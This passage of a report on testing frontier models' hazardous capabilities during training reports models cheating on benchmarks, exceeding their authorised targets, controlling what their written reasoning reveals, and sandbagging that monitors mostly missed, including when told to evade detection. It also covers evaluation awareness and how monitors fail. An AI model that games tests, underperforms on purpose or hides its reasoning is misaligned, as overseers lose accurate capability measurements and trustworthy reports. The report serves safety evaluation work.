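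CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a similar reviewer model. The reviewer's instructions list the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, give examples of what to include and exclude, and add a general category for anything new. AISI combines a monitor with manual review of transcripts for all its published capability results. It found that asking the model instead is unreliable, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

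Human review is hard to fit into a checkpoint schedule. With 200 tasks, five attempts at each and a 30% success rate, every checkpoint produces 300 successful transcripts, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. A developer could have people read only the successes that the monitor flags, those on tasks that no earlier checkpoint had solved, and a random sample of the rest.

Closing the loopholes reduces the review needed. OpenAI ran an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the environment offline and prevents the model from installing software. After the model retrieves a flag, a second agent must confirm that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI made a similar change to SEC-bench Pro because the public grader could not trace a crash to its cause accurately enough. The added checks catch shortcuts that a flag check alone would accept, but they reintroduce the errors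 of model graders. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) take a more mechanical approach for machine-learning tasks. Each attempt starts in a fresh workspace, and software records every code change and every file the agent opens, which helps reveal tampering with the grader or use of the test answers.

METR advises against simply penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring function, then fixing them.

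### What later models show

Models still cheat, but some do so much more often than others. Every model in AISI's hacking tests attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability, but NIST's *Background* to the CAISI findings cites an experiment with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because AISI compared models from several developers, whose training methods seem to affect cheating at least as much as capability does.

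The newest models differ even more. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the testing company Gray Swan publishes its results, measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Among models released in November 2026, the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

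Lower rates of detected cheating make scores easier to trust, provided the cheating has really stopped. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's tests show that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, so monitoring that reasoning would give less reassurance about Astra than about Sol.

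### When a test reaches its ceiling

A test is saturated when its scores are so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly shows. If a model's odds of solving a typical task double, its success rate might rise from 50% to 67%, or from 99% to 99.5%. On a suite of 200 tasks, the first increase adds 33 solved tasks and the second adds one, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Several hazard tests became saturated in 2026. OpenAI used its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench to assess GPT-5.4 in March, but later retired both because they were saturated. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, although earlier exposure to the flaws may have inflated the result. Saturation also affects tests outside hacking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a study of what models can do without written reasoning, found that Astra scored at least 98% on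 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had saturated only four.

The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. One of OpenAI's research tests contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions, and the faulty grader in SEC-bench Pro limited models' scores. OpenAI also believes that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, even though Astra's raw score was 48%. If scores stop rising across checkpoints, the model may therefore have stopped improving, or the remaining tasks may be defective. Having an expert attempt the unsolved tasks can help determine which.

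Thresholds based on human performance also go out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models rapidly overtaking expert baselines, and once every checkpoint scores above the expert baseline, passing it is no longer informative. Harder tasks solve this, but their scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI replaced the flaws in one version of ExploitBench with ones that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. A developer can link the old and new versions of a test by running both on a few saved checkpoints, as with a new prompt or tool.

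The table shows which kinds of test could realistically run on every evaluated checkpoint.

| Domain and task | Grader | Main step left out | Use on every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: exploiting known flaws | Exact check, with a model checking the method | Choosing targets and evading defenders | Good for short tasks in isolated environments |
| Cyber: attacking an emulated network | Exact check | Active defenders and real-world clutter | Selected checkpoints, because attempts are long |
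| Biology: written knowledge | Multiple choice | Laboratory work | Good as a first screen, with refusals counted separately |
| Biology: troubleshooting | Model with an expert rubric | Carrying out the repair | Useful for trends if experts re-mark samples |
| Biology: predicting experiments | Numerical measure | Creating and testing a design | Possible, but thresholds are uncertain |
| Chemistry: written knowledge and advice | Multiple choice or a model with a rubric | Practical chemical work | Possible, but few separate tests exist |
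| Biology and chemistry: uplift | People and laboratories | Intent and large-scale production | Not feasible |
| AI research: code and training speed | Unit tests and numerical measures | Choosing questions and running frontier-scale training | Short tasks only |
| Autonomy: long software tasks | Exact checks and numerical measures | Obtaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Selected checkpoints, with transcript review |

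## What an unfinished model's score says about the finished one

A checkpoint's score usually understates what the finished model will be able to do. Suppose a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training solves 10% of a suite's hacking tasks, and the finished model solves 40%. The remaining training accounts for that 30-point gap. Experts with better prompts and tools than the automated script then get the finished model to solve 60%, so weak elicitation accounts for another 20 points. They also get it to run a phishing campaign, an ability that neither score reflects because the suite doesn't test it.

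Finding better prompts and untested abilities takes experts, but a developer can automatically estimate the effect of the remaining training. It can test the checkpoint in a way that suits an unfinished model, or give a copy a small amount of the later training and test that copy.

### Why a raw checkpoint scores low

During pre-training, a model learns only to continue text. Given a hacking task, it may write a second task in the same style instead of attempting the first. *No Second Run* describes an extreme example from a pilot run, in which a model asked for a dinner recommendation switched to a stock multiple-choice question about whether a sentence makes sense, and answered that. The team blamed poorly filtered synthetic data, but whatever the cause, a grading script would mark any such reply wrong, even if the model could have answered the original question correctly. A raw checkpoint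 has also had little or no practice at calling tools in the format an agent test expects.

The learning rate also lowers scores, because it usually stays high until late in the run. While it is high, each batch moves the weights so far that they keep jumping around a good setting without settling into it. This also makes scores vary more from one checkpoint to the next. Reducing the rate lets the weights settle, which raises scores by itself. NVIDIA, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens and cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026).

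Developers of ordinary models can often accept low early scores. Ciarfaglia and colleagues ran only a small core set of tests on early checkpoints, to confirm that training was on course. A developer looking for hazards needs to estimate the finished model's score, and can't do that by adding a fixed correction to every raw score. *No Second Run* warns that developers can raise a base model's score by mixing in fine-tuning data early, but that this reduces what post-training can add. Two checkpoints with the same raw score may therefore still improve by quite different amounts.

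### Tests that suit an unfinished model

One remedy is to score answer probabilities instead of written answers. The software gives the model a question followed by each possible answer separately, and calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusted for length. The most probable option counts as the model's choice, so the model does not have to follow instructions or write anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method on 1,076 questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Because the model sees only one option at a time, it cannot compare them. This is useful because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for random guessing. The method also usually takes less compute than scoring written answers, because the model generates no text.

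Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, apply a similar idea to long solutions. They feed a model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and record how well the model predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the right next step. They combine these records into 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable. To choose a measure for forecasting, they fit a curve to the earlier checkpoints in their sample and keep the one that best predicts the later checkpoints.

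Patel and colleagues tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on the model's general prediction error and 5.5 for one based on compute. But the method was the most accurate of the three on only five benchmarks, and on one it was off by 6.9 points. They did not test it on agent tasks. A developer could try it on the transcript of a successful exploit, but would first have to show that the resulting measure predicts success at hacking.

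A few-shot prompt can also get around the problem by placing several solved examples before the question. A text predictor tends to continue the pattern and answer in the same form. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples in one of their tests. The prompts are longer, but if every question uses the same examples, the server can process them once and reuse the result.

The best format can change as training proceeds. *No Second Run* scored checkpoints by answer probability, with few-shot prompts and with no examples. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the formats' ranking changed during training, so the paper used the highest score at each checkpoint. Each extra format requires another run of the tests. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result slightly upwards, but in a hazard test that bias is easier to accept than a missed skill.

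A raw checkpoint needs more training before it can work with tools for hours, and none of these formats provides that. For agent tests, the developer has to train a copy of the checkpoint.

### A short fine-tune of each checkpoint

In a fine-tuning probe, the developer copies a checkpoint, briefly trains the copy on a fixed set of instructions and good answers, runs the tests on it and then discards it. This doesn't affect the main training run. Because every copy gets the same fine-tuning, differences between their scores should mostly reflect differences between the checkpoints.

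*No Second Run* applied such a probe to 23 checkpoints of a model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning set contained 6.33 billion tokens, almost all of it mathematics, science and code. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, the average score before fine-tuning stayed near 65, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A developer looking only at the scores before fine-tuning might have concluded that the model had stopped improving. The two averages come from different benchmarks, so only their trends are comparable.

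The checkpoints also ranked differently after fine-tuning. Among 13 earlier checkpoints, which received two passes through the fine-tuning set, the rank correlation between raw and fine-tuned scores was 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. Among ten later ones, which received one pass, it was 0.44. Some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, because the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and the later scores were close together.

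*ZGCM-1* (2026), a September report on an open 7-billion-parameter model, shows a much larger change during mid-training. After the short fine-tune, the checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 35.83% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, and the one from the end of mid-training scored 74.12%. Mid-training supplied only about an eighth of the tokens up to that point. The last checkpoint's fine-tune made three passes through the data and the others made two, so the extra pass may explain some of the increase.

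Mid-training also included instructions and worked reasoning, and the score on an instruction-following test rose from 29.57% to 72.64%. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from answering in the required form. For forecasting, it hardly matters how much came from this and how much from added knowledge, since the finished model will have the knowledge and answer in the required form. The forecast would still have been too low, because the released model, which had much more fine-tuning and reasoned at length before answering, scored 97.1% on MATH-500.

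A short fine-tune can also hide ability. At the end of pre-training, ZGCM-1 scored about 60% on the knowledge test MMLU without fine-tuning, but 44% after it. The test without fine-tuning used only a subset of the questions, and the scoring may have differed, so the fine-tune did not necessarily damage the model's knowledge. It makes sense to run knowledge tests on both the raw checkpoint and the fine-tuned copy, and keep the higher score.

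These are all general benchmarks, not hazard tests. To forecast hacking ability, a developer would probably need to include harmless tool use in the fine-tuning data, or the copy might fail because it can't operate the test environment. The data should also contain few refusals, because refusals distort hazard scores.

The compute needed for fine-tuning depends on how many checkpoints are fine-tuned. In the example run of 20 trillion tokens and 1,000 evaluated checkpoints, fine-tuning one checkpoint with a single pass through 6.33 billion tokens takes about 0.03% of the training compute. Fine-tuning every checkpoint would take 32%, before any tests, and fine-tuning every twentieth would take 1.6%.

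### Lowering the learning rate or averaging checkpoints

A developer can remove the effect of a high learning rate by training a copy of the model further while lowering the rate to nearly zero, then testing the copy. This imitates the end of pre-training, but it takes a lot of data. In its estimate for a run like Nemotron 3 Super's, NVIDIA assumes four such copies, two trained on 1.5 trillion tokens each and two on 0.5 trillion each. Together they would take about 16% of the pre-training compute. Even one 0.5-trillion-token copy would take 2.5% of the 20-trillion-token run, so this method suits only a handful of milestones.

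Averaging checkpoints is much cheaper. The developer takes several recent checkpoints from the same run and averages each weight across them. *WSM* (2025), a paper on learning-rate schedules, derives a connection between this operation and a falling learning rate, which a small example makes visible. Let *M*<sub>0</sub> be one checkpoint, *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>4</sub> the next four, and *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>4</sub> the changes in the weights from each checkpoint to the next. Then

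(*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub> + *M*<sub>3</sub> + *M*<sub>4</sub>) / 4 = *M*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub> + ¾*d*<sub>2</sub> + ½*d*<sub>3</sub> + ¼*d*<sub>4</sub>.

The average contains the full first change but only a quarter of the last, much as if the developer had been reducing the step size. The match is approximate because smaller steps would have taken the model along a different path.

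ByteDance tested averaging checkpoints on models with up to 200 billion parameters in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). For one 100-billion-parameter model still training at a constant learning rate, averaging raised the HumanEval score from 54.3 to 61.6. The researchers also split a smaller model's run in two at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on another 250 billion, lowering the learning rate in only one. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch performed much better than the other branch at first and about the same later.

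NVIDIA found a steady but smaller effect. It averaged checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the best result each time. This raised the mean score on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points until NVIDIA began lowering the learning rate. The gain then shrank and had almost disappeared by the end of training, as it should if averaging and a lower learning rate have the same effect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) likewise reports that averaging checkpoints after the learning rate had fallen was not a decisive source of extra capability.

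Averaging checkpoints can lower scores early in training, when the weights are changing quickly. After 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unaveraged model. An average also lags behind the newest checkpoint. For its 100-billion-parameter model, ByteDance found that averaging checkpoints about 80 billion tokens apart worked best. Ten such checkpoints are 360 billion tokens old on average, which puts the average 18 evaluated checkpoints behind in the example run. A skill the model has only just learned could be weak or absent in the average, so a developer should test the newest checkpoint as well.

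| Method | Extra cost in the 20-trillion-token run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score answer probabilities | None, and often a saving | Needs a fixed set of answers or a written solution |
| Few-shot prompts | Longer prompts, and another run of the tests for each format | Little help with long agent tasks |
| Short fine-tune of a copy | 0.03% of training compute per checkpoint, plus tests | Results depend on the fine-tuning data |
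| Lower the learning rate on a copy | 2.5% of training compute per checkpoint, plus tests | Too expensive for more than a few checkpoints |
| Average recent checkpoints | Storage and another run of the tests | Slow to reflect new skills |

### Predicting sudden gains

All these methods improve the estimate of what a checkpoint can do now or could do after a little more training. They are less useful for predicting an ability that is absent at one checkpoint and strong soon afterwards.

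Some sudden gains come from the scoring. Suppose a hacking task has ten steps, and the model must complete all of them. If it has a 50% chance of completing each step, it solves the task 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step, it solves 2.8%, and at 90%, 35%. The skill has grown steadily, but the score rises sharply only at the end. Partial credit, as in ExploitBench, would show the growth earlier. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which forecasts benchmark scores directly from training compute, cites evidence that some apparent jumps are artefacts of the scoring and that others may be real breaks in how the model learns.

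In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that jumps remained on two benchmarks even when they scored answer probabilities. To predict such jumps, they proposed fine-tuning checkpoints on the task being tested. When they did this with small open models, the fine-tuned copies began to beat random guessing earlier in pre-training than the raw checkpoints did. More fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still.

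Their forecast uses the model's prediction error on ordinary text, *L*, as the measure of progress. *L* falls during pre-training, and they describe a test score as

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *B* is roughly the score from guessing, *E* is the error level at which the score starts to rise, and *A* is how steeply it then rises. They fine-tuned checkpoints on different amounts of data, *D*, and fitted the curve *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)<sup>α</sup> + *C*. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt predicts when a model without fine-tuning will begin to succeed. The predictions were close on all four benchmarks tested. In some cases, models with a quarter of the necessary compute were enough.

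Applying this method to a dangerous skill requires training examples of that skill, often at least several hundred. It also creates copies of the model that are better at the dangerous task than anything the developer had before, and these need protecting. The method forecasts when the score will start to rise, but not how high it will go.

A more recent approach is to monitor components inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it develops an internal component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points and raised an alarm when this component reached a set strength. The alarm came a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the ability appeared. An alarm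 based on the training error gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then kept the rule fixed and tested it on new models. It predicted the right interval for all 10 runs with a wider model and for 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But in a language Howe designed so that the component was useful for something else, the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs where the model could not learn induction. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the batch size changed the length of the warning by a factor of about 2.3.

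This is good evidence that some sudden gains have detectable precursors. To use the method for dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to know which internal component develops before, say, the ability to write exploits. Howe claims success only for small models and for abilities whose precursors are already known.

### Forecasting through reinforcement learning

By the time reinforcement learning (RL) starts, the model usually follows instructions and can use tools, so its raw score is less misleading. But RL can turn a very rare success into a reliable skill. *ZGCM-1* describes a common set-up in which training compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison, and the system replaces the problem.

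Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task and earns a reward only for a full solution. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in those 16. At one in 100, the chance is 15%, and at one in ten it is 81%. Learning can therefore be slow for a long time and then speed up as successes become common enough to reinforce. Rewards for partial success, which ZGCM-1 used for code, let the model start learning sooner.

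Two checkpoints that both score 0% may end training with very different capabilities. A developer that makes five attempts per task will usually see no success, whether the model's success rate is one in 100 or one in 1,000. With 300 attempts, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at the higher rate, but only a 26% chance at the lower. Before a long RL run, it could be worth making many more attempts at short, unsolved hazard tasks to find those the model can occasionally solve. This would not identify every skill that RL might add, because practice on one task can improve performance on another.

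The most direct way to forecast the finished model's score is to give the unfinished model a trial run of RL. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave a near-final checkpoint of its open model gpt-oss-120b more RL, with a web browser and expert biology data, to make it as capable in biology as possible. Hazard scores rose, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on the other biology tests. This experiment started near the end of training, so it doesn't show how well the same trial on a much earlier checkpoint would predict the finished model's score.

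Smoother measures may also help with forecasts after pre-training. Patel and colleagues extrapolated their curves to nearly twice the training compute for post-training checkpoints of an Olmo 3 reasoning model, with an average error of 3.8% of each measure's range. Ranking the checkpoints by these measures gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84. The benchmarks covered reasoning in mathematics, science and programming, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn to use hacking tools.

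### Hazard scores on open models

The intermediate checkpoints released with *Deep Ignorance* let others study how a hazard score develops during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, stopping once the ordinary version reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. That score is only four points above what a model could get by always picking the longest answer, so a rise from 25% to 50% might partly reflect the model learning that shortcut. To reduce this problem, the researchers also tested the models on the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

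General benchmarks suggest that different hazards may appear at different points in training. *ZGCM-1* gives scores for 54 raw checkpoints from 4.2 trillion tokens of pre-training. By about 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its pre-training gain on MMLU, but only 76% of its gain on HumanEval. If hazard tests follow the same pattern, scores on written biology questions would level off before hacking scores did.

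A model can also get a low hazard score either because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't show it, and the cause affects what later training will do. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. These models scored low and largely stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. Other models had seen the dangerous text and then received safety training to suppress what they had learned. They also scored low, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles brought the knowledge back. A developer could use a similar fine-tune to check which cause explains a checkpoint's low score. Even the filtered models' results are of limited use for forecasting, because mid-training can supply hundreds of billions of tokens.

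*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) says that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That inference is weaker for a checkpoint that will later learn to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology they had never learned when given a passage containing the answer.

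## What experts find that automated tests miss

Even a finished model can usually do more than an automated suite records. The suite may give the model too little computing time or poor tools (weak elicitation), or it may contain no task that needs the dangerous skill (missing coverage). Experts can correct for both. In the best-documented recent case, OpenAI's assessment of Astra, experts added realistic targets and much more time, and carefully checked the results, without giving the model hints.

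### What a larger budget reveals

The clearest measurements of weak elicitation come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI gave agents far more tokens than usual and recorded how much they had solved at each level of token use, which gave each model a curve instead of a single score. About 8% of its hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. An evaluator using a smaller limit would have recorded these tasks as failures.

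AISI expressed the effect as a time horizon at an 80% chance of success, instead of METR's 50%. For the best current models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. AISI found this pattern across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, though individual tasks varied widely. Its simulated attack on a corporate network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the pattern holds for longer attacks, a test suite limited to 50 million tokens per attempt could not detect whether a model can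 carry out a week-long attack.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. Among models released over the past year, time horizons rose about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. AISI compared finished models, but later checkpoints within one training run could also make better use of extra tokens. A low token limit would then make the model's progress look slower than it is.

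On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual compute limit. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A low limit may therefore distort the results of written biology tests less than those of hacking tests.

A suite that accepts only one answer would also miss successes that come on a later try. In their hacking tests, McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether it had completed the task and let it keep trying if it had not. This is realistic because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked.

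### Tools, repeated attempts and refusals

The software around a model, called its harness, can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* quotes the test's organisers as saying that Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another. Hardware has a smaller effect. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on a coding benchmark between the test machines with the most and least resources.

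Allowing repeated attempts also raises a model's measured success. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, ran it several times on ten long hacking scenarios. Astra succeeded on 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The second figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. For a fixed number of tokens, though, many short attempts are not always better than one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens across attempts helped most on written questions and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent computer environment. Their comparison did not include hacking tasks.

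Fine-tuning gives mixed results, depending on what it adds. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to refuse. This version scored higher than the ordinary one on a test of virus–host interactions (0.45 versus 0.42) but lower on a test of protein function (0.35 versus 0.40). Removing refusals lets testers see knowledge a model already has but adds none, unlike the extra biology training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b.

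Outside testers often cannot remove a model's refusals, and when a model refuses nearly every question, its score mostly measures its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when the benchmarking company Vals AI tested it.

Readers of published results can't easily tell how much ability the testers failed to bring out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the weakest parts of all the developers' reports it examined. Reading transcripts can help, because they show whether an agent lacked the skill or ran out of time. AISI increasingly does this in addition to measuring pass rates, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which notes that a pass rate alone doesn't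 show what better engineering would achieve.

### How OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems (ones with extra protections against attack) and turn them into working exploits without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

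Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench did not show whether it could break into a well-defended system without being told how, because the benchmark supplies known flaws in a single part of a browser. Earlier exposure to published flaws could also have helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that to take control of the program. The score was still useful as a warning, since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 78.5%. OpenAI also measured a higher score for Astra than for Sol on ExploitGym, 42.4% against 30.3%, but that result did not show whether Astra could break into such a system either.

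OpenAI therefore had its own security experts run Astra against a widely used browser and the kernel (core) of an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task). The experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. A script that checked only whether the attack worked would have wrongly recorded a success against a hardened browser. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and Astra did so in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control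 of the operating system.

| Test of Astra | Result | Main limitation as evidence for the Critical rating |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Known flaws, some of which Astra may have remembered |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | Known flaws, with a description supplied |
| Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test | 10 of 22 targets, against 1 for Sol | Single pieces of software without their outer layers of defence |
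| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Working attacks on one browser and one operating system | Only two targets |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol | No success against a fully hardened target |

Irregular's result is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's. In Irregular's tests, Astra found serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, and the two teams may also have differed in their budgets or in what they counted as hardened. OpenAI's success shows that Astra could break into at least some hardened software. OpenAI had to judge whether two such targets and a range of weaker ones amounted to "many" critical systems, and it decided that they did.

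Experts also contributed to the preliminary finding in August that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites their assessments alongside several days of internal evaluations.

A developer could not easily repeat the expert-led tests on every checkpoint, even with experts only supervising. The browser attack took 41 hours, and someone had to verify it. OpenAI also reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix them, the target is harder for later checkpoints, so their results are not comparable with earlier ones.

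### Disagreements in biology

In the clearest recent disagreements in biology, an automated score looked more alarming than the experts' conclusion. SecureBio tested whether Astra could get around biosecurity screening. The helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts reviewed the answer and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, so SecureBio was uncertain whether the approach would work in practice. The overall score barely changed, from 0.726 for Sol to 0.728 for Astra.

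Anthropic faced a broader version of this problem with Claude Mythos 5.1. The company uses two levels of concern for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The formal tests for CB-2 can no longer determine whether a model has reached that level because models keep saturating them, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the model's system card. Anthropic therefore adds red-teaming, trials with volunteers and tabletop exercises.

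Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a view the company holds "with some uncertainty". The commentary agrees that this is probably true but says the assessments have become "largely vibe checks". That criticism is fair because the assessments are hard to verify, though a saturated test would be no better. The judgement was already getting harder in June, when Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models.

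Automated scores can also understate a change. On two of SecureBio's tests, Astra did no better than Sol, scoring 65.9% against 66.5% on one and 61.6% against 67.6% on the other. Yet when SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol 69%. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the limits on time and compute. A developer whose suite contained only the first two tests would have seen no progress. In this case the specialists helped by choosing better tasks, which a developer could then add to its automated suite.

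### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the same high setting. The rates were much lower, 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, when OpenAI had models continue real coding work by its own staff in a simulated environment. The rate in the original work, which several different models had done, was 0.76%. All of these figures come from tests of how a model behaves, so the rate in hacking or biology tasks could be quite different.

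A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one suite of behavioural tests, which consisted of many variants of three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests when it didn't say so. In its later card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity seems to differ between tests and real use in most cases, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

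Two checkpoints can differ in how readily they recognise the same test suite, because reinforcement learning gives the model much practice on automatically graded tasks, and hazard tests look much like those tasks. During Astra's training, OpenAI saw a slight increase in reasoning about graders, rewards and monitoring. Running the suite on every checkpoint does not itself teach the model to recognise it, because testing leaves the weights unchanged and no memory of a test carries over to later checkpoints.

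When a model recognises a test, its capability score is distorted only if it then performs differently. It might try harder, but the worrying case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Suppose one checkpoint can solve 40% of the hacking tasks but recognises a quarter of them as tests and fails those on purpose, so it scores 30%. A later checkpoint can solve 45% but recognises two fifths of the tasks, so it scores 27%. The developer sees a small decline while the model's real ability is rising.

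### How well developers can detect sandbagging

There is little evidence that current models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being prompted to, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances. But OpenAI's experiments with instructed sandbagging in Astra show that monitoring could easily miss it. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of Astra's deliberate wrong answers on a hazardous knowledge test. On a set of coding tasks, it caught fewer than half, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by the model.

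Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave three older models documents warning that their abilities would be removed if they scored high. A simple warning had little effect. But after another model repeatedly rewrote the warning to make it more persuasive, GPT-4o-mini's score on basic arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0%, and the other two models' scores fell to 26.5% and 8.3%. On programming problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score hardly changed, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 86.6% to zero. If one simple warning has no effect, a developer therefore still knows little about how the model would respond to a different one.

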